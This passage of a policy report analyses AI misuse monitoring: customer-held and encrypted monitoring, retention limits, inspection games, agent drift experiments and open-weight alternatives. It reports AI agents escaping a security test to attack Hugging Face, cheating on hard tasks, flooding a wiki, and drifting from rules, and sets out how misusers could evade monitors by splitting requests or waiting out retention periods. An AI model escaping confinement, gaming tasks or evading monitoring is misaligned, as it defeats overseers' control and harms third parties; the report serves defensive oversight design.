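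In the earlier example, five related requests each score 0.55 and together pass a review threshold of 2.5. If each request came from a different EFS customer and the software scanned each customer's records separately, no customer's total would exceed 0.55 and the monitor would raise no alarm. The activist who switched between keys stolen from several companies in spring 2026 would have left evidence divided in this way.

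Anthropic could still compare alerts and account details, such as network addresses, across customers. This would help detect an attack split among several customers if each one's share was suspicious enough to trigger an alert. Where Amazon or Google runs the monitoring, that company might be the only one able to make the comparison, and it would not have the other's data.

PSP may have the same weakness. OpenAI cites misuse coordinated across accounts as one reason for building it, but doesn't say whether "related interactions" can include those of different customers. In principle, several customers could release their keys to one protected environment for a joint scan, but each would first need to be convinced that its competitors would learn nothing.

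### Who checks a flag

With EFS, the customer's staff decide whether a flag is correct, and they often know things that a provider's reviewer couldn't learn from the text. A bank's security team can find out with one phone call that the person probing its login page is a tester it hired. Anthropic would have only the conversation, where a hired tester and an intruder may look the same.

The customer also has to sort out false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a month and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand. The security team would receive 1,000 false alerts. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. The team may also have little practice recognising real misuse, since a single company might go years without a serious case.

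It isn't clear what the team can read. Abdullahi writes that the team reviews the flagged transcripts, but Exame reports that the customer's staff can't directly read the protected records in their own storage. A company might be able to use the ID numbers to find the conversations in its own ordinary logs, but if it doesn't keep any, it might have only a category and an ID number to investigate.

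PSP lets OpenAI take action even though nobody at the company can read the evidence. A hospital could lose access because software mistook a virologist's work for something dangerous. It could appeal by sharing the conversation, but the conversation might contain patient information that the hospital chose ZDR to protect. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

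### When the customer is the problem

Customer-held monitoring works best when someone has stolen an honest company's credentials. The alert goes to the company, which has the most reason to stop the thief and can cancel the stolen key itself. This monitoring also suits cases where a company's own agent has broken into an internal database without being asked to.

If the company itself is misusing the model, the same alert warns the company. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which should make this less common. But a front company might pass the checks, and in a small firm the person who receives the alerts could be the one misusing the model.

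An honest customer might also ignore an alert. Metz reports that the customer decides how to respond, and Anthropic's September announcement sets no deadline. Anthropic's usage policies still apply, so the company could presumably suspend a customer that never responded. But it would have to decide based on metadata, without knowing whether the customer had ignored a real attack or a long run of false alarms.

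A dishonest customer could also try to disable the monitoring, since it controls the storage and the keys. Anthropic rejects requests to Claude Fable 5 from organisations without the required retention settings. It could similarly cut off a customer whose records disappear or whose key stops working, but its API documentation doesn't describe such a check.

OpenAI has a stronger fallback in Safety Retention, which lets it read a customer's flagged content. But it must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a guilty customer time to stop. The rules also don't give OpenAI access to older conversations in the customer's own storage, where the evidence behind the first alarm would be.

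Being unable to read the records matters when a provider is considering going to the police. OpenAI's reviewers read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations before deciding, wrongly as it turned out, that she posed no imminent threat. With only a category and a severity level, they could not have judged whether she was planning an attack. Police would have to get the text from the customer, who might be the suspect.

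In the September announcement, a participant in the design of EFS says that bank security chiefs helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", but the announcement doesn't list those conditions. An exception for an imminent threat to life would address part of this problem, but the provider would need a way to obtain the text without the suspect's cooperation.

### Looking back with new knowledge

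When investigators learn of a new warning sign, a provider that can read its records can search them for it. With EFS or PSP, the provider would have to add the sign to its software and scan the stored records again. This could work if the records still exist and the software rescans those it has already checked. Anthropic doesn't say whether EFS rescans records, and OpenAI's announcement gives no storage period for PSP.

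Even if the software rereads old records, it can only run searches that someone has already thought of. Anthropic's analysts found the nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure by exploring records themselves, before the company had a detector for it. Neither system lets the provider's staff explore customers' conversations this way.

New detectors will also be harder to build. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic won't use EFS data to train its models or classifiers, so Anthropic will have to learn from internal tests and from customers whose conversations it can read. If a new kind of fraud works only inside banks, and the banks all use EFS, Anthropic may have few examples unless a bank chooses to share them.

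The customer's analysts are better placed to explore past use, but if they can't read the protected records, they need a second, readable copy. For example, a bank that wanted to investigate its own use would have to keep ordinary logs as well, protect them from leaks and decide when to delete them.

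## Whether published retention periods help misusers who wait

People can usually find out how long records are kept, whether the provider or its customer holds them. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish 30-day periods, so a patient misuser could read the policy and wait for old conversations to be deleted. The provider has to decide whether that risk justifies publishing less about retention or keeping more records.

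### Why providers publish the period

Article 13 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires a company that collects personal data from someone to tell that person how long it will store the data or, if that is not possible, what criteria it uses to set the period. European regulators have advised that "as long as necessary" is too vague because people can't work out from it what will happen to their own data. California's privacy law, in the text reproduced by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, similarly requires companies to state how long they keep each category of data, or the criteria they use to decide.

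Business customers who use the API have to state the provider's retention period in their own privacy notices. With thousands of customers publishing it, the provider could hardly keep it secret.

### What waiting gains and costs

If a monitor stores requests for 30 days and needs to hold any two of the diploma forger's five telling requests at once, it has a 95% chance of doing so when those requests come at random times over 270 days. The chance is zero if the forger knows the limit and always waits more than 30 days between them.

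This is the best case for the forger. Five requests have four gaps between them, so the waiting alone takes 120 days. With a 90-day retention period, the waiting would take 360 days, so a longer period slows patient misusers as well as catching hurried ones. An intruder who paused for a month between steps would give the victim time to change passwords and repair the flaw. Waiting adds much less delay to a project that already has long gaps, such as laboratory work.

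The forger also has to know which requests are telling, and must never need a quick answer to a follow-up question. If each of the five requests had a one-in-five chance of leading to another telling question within the month, only about 33% of forgers would get through all five without asking one (0.8⁵).

Flagged text and scores can also be kept longer than the 30 days, and a user may not know which conversations the classifiers have flagged. A running total can keep growing no matter how long the user waits between requests.

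Accounts, models and rules also change during a long project. Anthropic changed its retention rules for its most capable models in June 2026 and again in September. A new classifier might block a question the old one allowed. Changes can also help a misuser, as when Anthropic loosened its biology blocks in August.

Many known misusers were careless. One North Korean group signed up from internet addresses that researchers had already published, and the laboratories copying Claude shared payment methods between accounts. Misusers that providers never caught may have been more careful.

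There is no public evidence that misusers in the campaigns described earlier timed their activity to an AI provider's retention limit. This is only weakly reassuring, because anyone who did this well would be hard to catch and would leave few old records to reveal the pattern. But misusers can also separate their records without waiting, as the ScopeCreep developer did by using a new account for each conversation.

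Knowing the retention period therefore helps a misuser mainly when the requests reveal misuse only if read together, and the provider has neither flagged the early ones nor kept a summary of them.

### Why a predictable check can be weaker

Mathematicians study similar contests as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch someone who would gain by breaking a rule. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the simplest version has a single equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), in which both sides act at random. If the inspector always came, nobody would break the rule and the visits would be wasted, but if the inspector never came, breaking the rule would be safe.

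*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a more general game in which the inspector has fewer inspections than there are days, and the other player can see each inspection happen. The smallest case has two days, one inspection and one possible violation. The inspector loses a point if the violation succeeds and gains a point by catching it.

If the inspector announces a visit on Monday, the violator waits until Tuesday and the inspector loses a point. Announcing Tuesday fails in the same way. Von Stengel's formula tells the inspector to come on Monday with a probability of one-third, and otherwise on Tuesday. The inspector's average result is then the same whichever plan the violator chooses:

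violate on Monday: ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−1) = −⅓

violate on Tuesday only if the inspection came on Monday: ⅓ × (−1) + ⅔ × 0 = −⅓

Unpredictable timing reduces the inspector's loss from one point to a third of a point with the same number of inspections. The inspector can reveal the method and needs to hide only the day. In a version of the game where one side's loss isn't necessarily the other's gain, von Stengel finds that the inspector does better by openly committing to the random schedule, because the other player then obeys the rule as long as an inspection remains.

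A field experiment supports this. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, studied a Chilean ban on selling hake, an overfished species, during its September breeding season. They randomly assigned which markets were inspected and sent people posing as shoppers to see who still sold the fish. Unpredictable inspections reduced the availability of hake by about 19 percentage points compared with markets that had neither inspections nor a consumer information campaign. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Both estimates have standard errors of 8 or 9 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Inspecting twice a week worked less well than inspecting once, perhaps because sellers learned the inspectors' routine sooner.

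*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) found that effort in American nursing homes fell after an inspection and rose as the next one approached. It estimated that unpredictable timing could raise effort as much as 12% more inspections would. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI developers, who could use a predictable inspection schedule to tidy their documents or influence how staff behave.

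Unlike these inspectors, a provider's monitor can check every request, but its record of earlier requests is limited. Predictable inspections can work well if the traces of a violation last until the next visit. A retention limit, however, removes those traces on a known date.

### Deleting records at random

A provider could make that date unpredictable. Suppose it gives every record the same small chance of deletion at each moment, so that records last 30 days on average. The share that survives for t days follows an exponential curve:

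share remaining = e^(−t/30)

| Age of record | Fixed 30-day limit | Random deletion averaging 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 100% | 79% |
| 15 days | 100% | 61% |
| 31 days | 0% | 36% |
| 60 days | 0% | 13.5% |
| 90 days | 0% | 5% |

Both policies store the same amount on average. If the forger makes two revealing requests 31 days apart, the provider has a 36% chance of still having the first when the second arrives under random deletion, and no chance under the fixed limit. If the two requests come at random times over 270 days, the chances are nearly equal, at about 20% with random deletion and 21% with the fixed limit.

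Random deletion loses much more in fast cases. By day 15, it has removed 39% of the records, so someone investigating a two-week attack would have large gaps in the evidence. Most of the published campaigns left recognisable evidence within a month. The provider would weaken its response to known misuse to guard against a tactic that nobody has publicly documented.

With random deletion, a provider also could not truthfully promise to delete everything within 30 days, or within any other period, because an exponential curve never reaches zero. About one record in 400 would last 180 days. A provider with a million sessions a day would still have about five of each day's sessions a year later.

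The provider would also struggle to justify keeping the longest-lasting records. Thomas Helbing's *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, notes that the regulation's preamble limits storage to a "strict minimum" and that companies may not store data as a precaution for unspecified purposes. A user could reasonably ask why the provider kept one harmless conversation for six months and deleted another the same day.

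A cap would solve part of this problem. If the provider chose each record's lifetime uniformly at random between 0 and 60 days, the average would still be 30 days, and the provider could promise a maximum of 60. About 48% of records would survive to day 31. But a misuser could then wait 61 days, and ordinary users would have a weaker promise than before.

It would be easier to keep the fixed limit and randomise the reviews. If a provider chose 5% of accounts at random each month for close review, an account active for nine months would have a 37% chance of at least one review. The reviewer would still see only the latest 30 days, so this would help only if they could recognise something suspicious in a single request. Reviewers would also read the conversations of many people whom nobody suspects.

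### Cash deposits below $10,000

Banking offers a long precedent for a published limit. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers try to avoid this by splitting up their deposits, which is called structuring. The Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024).

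The government kept the reporting threshold public and added other rules. Since 1987, banks have had to add up a customer's cash transactions over a day. Structuring is also a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers anyone who acts "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules, and the copy published by FindLaw gives a maximum of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Banks must also report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect structuring, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2025). A customer who deposits $6,000 on each of two days avoids the automatic report, but the bank may still have to report the deposits as suspicious.

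These rules also catch honest people, such as a shopkeeper who banks $9,000 in takings every day. The American Banker opinion piece *It's time to do away with the obsolete currency transaction report* counts more than 500,000 structuring reports in one year and argues that police rarely respond to them. A Treasury official has also criticised the time spent reporting legitimate businesses for structuring, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*. In October 2025 the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, and the banking regulators clarified that a transaction does not need a report just because it is near $10,000 (Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025)).

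Some police agencies told GAO that adding transactions together produced large totals that mixed unrelated people's transactions and gave them no useful information. The combined requests of a reseller's customers pose a similar problem.

FinCEN also changes the threshold temporarily where it sees a higher risk. In parts of Texas and New Mexico, it has lowered the threshold to $1,000 until 1 March 2027 for businesses such as money transmitters and cheque cashers, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). An AI provider could similarly announce a longer retention period for one model or subject, with an end date. The Treasury secretary, however, told Congress in September that the administration was moving towards looser reporting rules nationally, according to Hill's *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds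 For Banks* (2026).

The precedent only partly fits AI misuse, because a misuser who waits for the provider to delete a conversation may leave no pattern to find. A bank still has its record of a small deposit years later, so investigators can reconstruct a pattern of structuring. An AI provider could ban deliberate spacing in its terms of use, but it would need a lasting record to distinguish an evader from someone who simply asks one question a month.

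### What to publish and what to keep secret

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security designers have since applied this principle widely, and it is a reason not to rely on a secret retention period. Employees would know the period, and users could estimate it because the GDPR lets them ask what data a company holds about them.

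The parts of a detection system that are kept secret should also be easy to change. A provider can change a score threshold or a list of suspicious combinations overnight, but when it changes its retention period, it has to update its notices, and its customers may have to update their contracts, as many complained in 2026.

A provider has good reason to publish its retention periods but keep its exact detection rules secret. Users need to know how long the provider will keep a conversation before they decide what to type, but they don't need to know which score triggers a review or when the software will next scan stored records. A misuser who knew that score could try to stay just below it.

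The provider should still test its monitor as if misusers had learned the rules. Brown and colleagues did something similar by letting their testers see the monitor's scores and clusters.

Secrecy also makes it harder for people to challenge a mistaken ban. For significant decisions made entirely by software, Article 13 requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". A provider that banned people automatically would probably have to explain in general terms what its system looks for.

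### Comparing the remedies

The most direct way to counter waiting is to keep signals derived from conversations for longer than the text itself. Suppose a provider lists the components each user obtains and keeps each entry for a year. A forger who needs five components, and wants no two of them listed at the same time, has to wait more than four years in total. The provider has to disclose that retention period too, but few people could use such a slow schedule. The provider will still miss any component that nobody thought to include in the list.

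Another remedy is to stop deleting an account's records when something looks suspicious. Suppose each of the forger's five requests, all more than 30 days apart, has a 20% chance of triggering such a hold. A hold triggered by any of the first four would preserve that request and the next one, so the chance of having at least two requests on record together would be 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). With only two revealing requests, it would be 20%.

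A hold can't restore conversations the provider has already deleted, so the provider has to place it on weak evidence, which means also holding harmless users' conversations. If 2% of accounts were on hold at any time, a service with ten million accounts would be keeping conversations from 200,000 of them beyond the normal limit.

Publishing criteria instead of exact retention periods would be the least useful response. A misuser who didn't know whether the period was 30 or 90 days could wait 90, while a user who had asked about a diagnosis couldn't tell when the conversation would be deleted. A provider that deletes records on a 30-day timer also can't easily argue that it can't state the period.

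Criteria make more sense for exceptions, because nobody knows how long an investigation will take. OpenAI already makes an open-ended exception to its 30-day limit on API logs. Anthropic's two-year limit on flagged text is more informative, because users know the latest date their text will be deleted, even if a classifier flagged it by mistake.

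## Watching long-running agents for gradual changes in behaviour

An agent can become less safe without anyone misusing it. In that case, nobody is waiting for records to be deleted, and detection depends mainly on what the owner compares the agent's behaviour with.

OpenAI's Dots, always-on personal assistants launched on 29 September 2026, may run long enough for gradual changes in behaviour to matter. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, learns from its user's feedback and can use what it knows from a ChatGPT conversation in Slack. When it has no task, it does background research with read-only access, so it can't send messages or change anything. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) adds that users can set rules for which actions a Dot can take alone, which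 need approval and which are forbidden. By March, a user who set those rules in September may have an agent with six months of memories and instructions that nobody has reviewed as a whole.

### How an agent changes while its model stays the same

An agent's behaviour can change over time even though using a model doesn't change its parameters. The agent also acts on the text it reads before each step, and that text changes every day.

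Some gradual changes in an agent's behaviour come from its stored memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant at a medical practice that keeps notes on one diabetic patient and later copies them into a reply to another. Saving the notes was reasonable, and so was the second patient's question.

Instructions also accumulate. A user might exempt small purchases from approval, then purchases from regular suppliers, then anything urgent. Each exception may be sensible, but together they could cover most of what the agent buys.

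The agent also gets feedback from its surroundings. If a user praises quick work and complains about questions, the agent may record a preference for fewer questions. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent learns a clumsy workaround for a simple task and keeps using it.

Finally, an agent may work from summaries of its own past, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the history gets too long, the agent's software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule stated only in that history, the agent loses it.

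A sudden failure differs from drift because the agent behaves normally until one task goes wrong. A silent model update, in which the provider changes the model behind a service without telling users, can look like drift, but it affects new agents with empty memories as well as old ones, and they all change at about the same time.

### Rules lost in summaries

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what happens when a summary drops a rule. Seven models worked through nine tasks. Each task set a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later included a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. After the context was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rule 30% of the time on average, with rates from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

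Most of this comes from the summaries. The agent broke the rule 38% of the time when the summary dropped it, and never when the summary kept it. Violations rose far more for company-specific rules than for general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number, which models tend to follow without a reminder. Chen used very short summaries, which lose more information. Copying the rules word for word into the context after every compaction brought violations back to zero and took about 47 tokens.

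When an agent repeatedly summarises its work, each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule rarely returns and the losses add up over a long task. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating. On average, about 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

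Salle and colleagues also studied 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An owner who checks only whether the work gets done could easily miss these losses. Two of the models did equally well on their tasks whether compaction happened often or rarely.

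Losing the rules does not explain the cheating in these experiments, because agents began cheating before the first compaction. Chen's results are better evidence that losing a rule changes behaviour, since the same models obeyed the rule when it was in their context.

### What ordinary conversations leave in memory

Xu and colleagues found that routine chat changed an agent's files about as much as planted attacks did. They tested 70 routine conversations, covering seven patterns of interaction and five kinds of everyday help in English and Chinese, and another 280 versions that each contained one planted instruction. They ran every conversation three times, always starting from clean files.

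Xu and colleagues rated the changes to each file from 0 to 3 for confirmation, tool use and unsupervised action. They averaged the three ratings, multiplied the average by a weight of up to 3 depending on the file's importance, and added up the files' scores. The worst possible change to the main memory file would score 9 on its own. The four models averaged between 3.9 and 6.7 after routine conversations. Scores were lower, but still above zero, in 50 conversations that the researchers built from real chat logs.

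After each interaction, their defence, StateGuard, inspects what the agent added to its files and undoes risky edits. In the best version, three models vote on each edit. This version cut average scores across all the conversations from 4.35–6.42 to 0.03–0.14 and missed only 4–5% of risky edits, but it also undid 49–61% of harmless ones.

A user would soon notice if an assistant forgot half of what it had learned. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful edits instead. If an agent made 20 harmless edits a day, the user would get 10 to 12 unnecessary questions and might start approving edits without reading them.

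The files were reset after each conversation, so the experiment shows how far one conversation can shift an agent's behaviour but not what happens over months. Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied longer histories by giving office assistants up to about 4,000 messages. After every 200 messages, they ran the same 40 test requests on a read-only copy of the memory. They then repeated each request without memory and counted only the violations that memory had caused.

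Assistants that searched their whole history caused more violations as that history grew, reaching rates of 30% to 50%. Those that relied mainly on recent messages stayed at around 10% to 20%. These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend, though. Shuffling the messages did not remove the trend, which suggests the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

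Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an assistant on 1,867 real emails from Enron, an energy company that was approaching collapse, and compared it with an assistant that had no memory. Total violations rose over time, but they also rose for the assistant without memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. Without this comparison, an owner who saw the rising total might have mistaken a change in the emails for a change in the agent.

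### Goals in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, while emails and news stories pushed it towards the other goal. They compared the share of the budget that each agent invested according to its goal with the share in a run without pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2. They averaged the scores over 20 runs with different random events.

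With a plain instruction to maximise profits, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. More emphatic instructions greatly reduced drift. In a harder test, agents had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to another. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs.

Agents drifted more by failing to sell old investments than by buying the wrong new ones. A monitor that checks only for forbidden actions would miss both this kind of drift and an agent that stops asking for confirmation.

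To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, and the agents drifted much less. They drifted more when the history was filled with examples of the agent replying with nonsense. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their own past, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

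*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 steps under the same pressure. But when these models were given a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

An owner therefore can't assume a better model will correct an agent that has already drifted, because the new model may inherit the old one's habits along with its records. But these simulations used deliberate pressure, and the models are now about a year old or more, so the scores do not estimate how fast a Dot would drift in ordinary use.

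### Fifteen days in simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents had memories, more than 120 tools and a town hall where they could vote on rules. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The rules banned theft, violence and arson.

The towns had diverged within the first week. The ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents all survived and committed no crimes. The town of Grok 4.1 Fast agents died out within four days, after 183 crimes according to Fortune (2026). The Gemini 3 Flash agents all survived but committed crimes throughout. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but still died out. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

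Fortune quotes the simulation's creators as writing that over long periods agents begin "exploring the boundaries". The crime figures are weak evidence for that. In the Gemini town, crimes accumulated at a nearly constant daily rate. In the mixed town, the running total levelled off, but only three agents were left by the end. The simulation shows that different models can behave very differently over two weeks, but this doesn't establish that any single agent's behaviour changed.

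Akkil and colleagues found that the same model behaved differently in the mixed town, among other models, than it did among copies of itself. An owner who approved an agent to work alone should therefore test it again before it joins a team.

Some quotable figures on drift come from simulations rather than from observing agents. *Agent Drift* (2026), for example, uses a simulation to project a 42% fall in task success.

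### A monitoring procedure

These experiments suggest a procedure that an owner or provider could follow:

1. When approving the agent, save its memory, instructions, permissions and model version. Run a fixed set of probes, which are test tasks with a known correct response, such as asking before a payment.
2. Repeat the same probes every week on a read-only copy of the agent, so that the tests don't become part of its memory.
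3. During real work, log which permissions the agent uses and how often it asks for confirmation when the original rules require it.
4. Compare the results with those from the day of approval.
5. Compare the agent's memory and instructions with the approved copy, looking for missing rules and new exceptions.

Running the probes with both the original and the current memory helps to identify the cause of a change:

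| Current model with original memory | Current model with current memory | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Gradual decline | Accumulated memories or instructions |
| No change | Sudden decline | One bad edit or a lost rule |
| Sudden decline | Sudden decline | Model or software update |

The logs from real work are harder to interpret than the probes because the work changes, as it did at Enron. But an owner can notice some changes in an agent's behaviour without statistics. If an agent that has only ever read a mailbox deletes a message, its owner can check at once whether anyone approved the deletion.

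Monitors can also read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but this may help less with Dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much Astra's reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour. That makes records of actions and memory edits more important.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose that at approval an agent asks for confirmation in 95% of 200 probes, and that its true rate then falls by one percentage point a week. To judge whether a difference between two weeks could be chance, the owner can calculate its standard error, which measures how much the difference typically varies by luck:

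standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/200 + p₂(1 − p₂)/200)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two weeks' rates. For rates of 95% and 94%, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 percentage points. A one-point fall is a little under half a standard error, far too small to trigger an alarm. The falls in the next two weeks are just as easy to dismiss.

After six weeks the rate is 89%, six points lower than in the first week. The standard error of the difference is 2.7 points, so the fall is about 2.2 standard errors. A monitor set to raise an alarm at two standard errors would probably detect it.

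| What the owner compares week six with | Difference | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| The week before (90%) | 1 point | 0.3 |
| Average of the previous four weeks (91.5%) | 2.5 points | 1.0 |
| The week of approval (95%) | 6 points | 2.2 |

A baseline averaged over the previous four weeks falls along with the agent's confirmation rate, so the gap between them stays at 2.5 points however long the decline lasts. After 25 weeks, the agent would skip confirmation in 30% of probes instead of 5%, but its latest result would still, on average, be within about one standard error of that baseline.

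A short retention period can have the same effect. If the owner keeps probe results for only 30 days, the oldest weekly result available is four weeks old, and the expected difference is only four points, or at most about 1.6 standard errors. The owner therefore needs to keep the approval results for as long as the agent runs, even if they delete everything else after a month.

People's expectations also shift as an agent changes. Someone who uses an agent every day compares it with how it behaved the day before and may stop noticing that it rarely asks questions. StateGuard has a similar weakness if it approves a series of edits that are each acceptable but together remove most of the agent's limits. Comparing the latest files with the originally approved version could catch this.

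A result of 2.2 standard errors justifies a closer look but does not prove drift. With an alarm set at two standard errors, about 2.3% of weekly checks would trigger it by chance, or roughly one a year for each agent. Running 2,000 probes at approval instead of 200 would make the baseline precise enough for the expected difference to pass two standard errors after five weeks instead of six. CUSUM could also combine the small shortfalls from several weeks, as long as it measured them against the approved rate.

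A fixed baseline causes trouble when the owner wants the agent to change. If the owner decides that the agent no longer needs to ask about bills under £50, it will ask less often and may trigger an alarm. The owner should record the new rule, run the probes again and use those results as the new baseline, while keeping the old results. Only a person's explicit decision should reset the baseline. If a note in the agent's own memory could reset it, the baseline would start drifting with the agent again.

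### Gradual and sudden incidents at OpenAI

The July break-in at Hugging Face was sudden. According to Scientific American, an OpenAI agent escaped its confinement during a security test, got online and tried to hack the company. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* attributes that incident and similar ones at Anthropic largely to operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and to very hard or impossible tasks that led them to cheat. Blocking the internet connection would have prevented the break-in, unlike comparing weekly probes.

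The Medicare breach in June also appears to have been sudden. It happened during a single research task, and the published accounts don't describe a gradual change in the model's behaviour beforehand.

The "wiki incident", as OpenAI calls it, lasted longer. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* dates the activity back to mid-May. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on 4 September.

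A long incident does not necessarily involve gradual change. The agents may have started posting heavily on the first day, or different agents may each have posted for a short time. To call it drift, investigators would need to know what the same agents did earlier and how their posting changed from week to week. Whether or not the behaviour drifted, a monitor that compared the agents' posts on outside websites with what OpenAI had approved could have raised an alarm at the first unapproved post.

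All three incidents began before Dots launched, and none is a clear case of slow drift. The evidence for drift comes mainly from experiments, partly because companies rarely publish the records that would reveal it. According to Engadget, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", then promised a framework for reporting such incidents. Fortune quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, as saying that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. If OpenAI's reports included when the behaviour started and how the agent had acted in the preceding weeks, outsiders could tell a gradual change from a sudden one.

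## What provider monitoring adds when open-weight models exist

A misuser banned by OpenAI or Anthropic can switch to an open-weight model and run it unseen, however long the company keeps its records. The harm that monitoring prevents therefore depends on how much less capable the misuser would be after switching.

### Calculating the marginal value

The marginal value of monitoring is the reduction in a misuser's chance of success, after allowing for what they could do with an unmonitored model:

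marginal value = chance of detection × (success with the monitored model − success with the best unmonitored model)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misuser has a 10% chance of success with a monitored model if not banned, and a 6% chance with the best unmonitored one. The provider has a 50% chance of detecting and banning the misuser in time. Half of misusers then keep their 10% chance and half fall back to 6%, so the average is 8%, and monitoring has lowered the chance of success by 2 percentage points. Without an unmonitored model to fall back on, banned misusers would have no chance, the average would be 5%, and monitoring would lower the chance by 5 points.

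The same calculation applies to longer storage. For the diploma forger with two telling requests spread over 270 days, keeping content for 90 days instead of 30 raises the chance that both requests are stored at the same time from 21% to 56%. The last column below assumes that the monitor always recognises the pair.

| Success with the best unmonitored model | Avoided with a 50% chance of detection | Extra avoided by storing 90 days instead of 30 |
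|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 3.5 points |
| 6% | 2 points | 1.4 points |
| 9% | 0.5 points | 0.35 points |
| 10% | 0 points | 0 points |

The formula leaves out deterrence and arrest. If fear of detection keeps the misuser off the monitored model, their chance falls to 6%, and monitoring avoids 4 points even though the provider catches nobody. If detection leads to an arrest, the misuser can't switch to another model, so monitoring avoids the full 5 points.

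### How far open models trail

From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points on its general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates GLM-5.2 as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8–10 months on private tests but only 4–6 months on public ones, perhaps because developers can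 prepare their models for public tests.

An average lag says little about any particular kind of misuse. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, overtook Claude Fable 5 on a leaderboard for website coding within a day of its July release. Fable 5 was then about five weeks old. In other fields the differences are much larger, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show:

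| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best US model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| Difficult security puzzles | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Olympiad science problems | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% |

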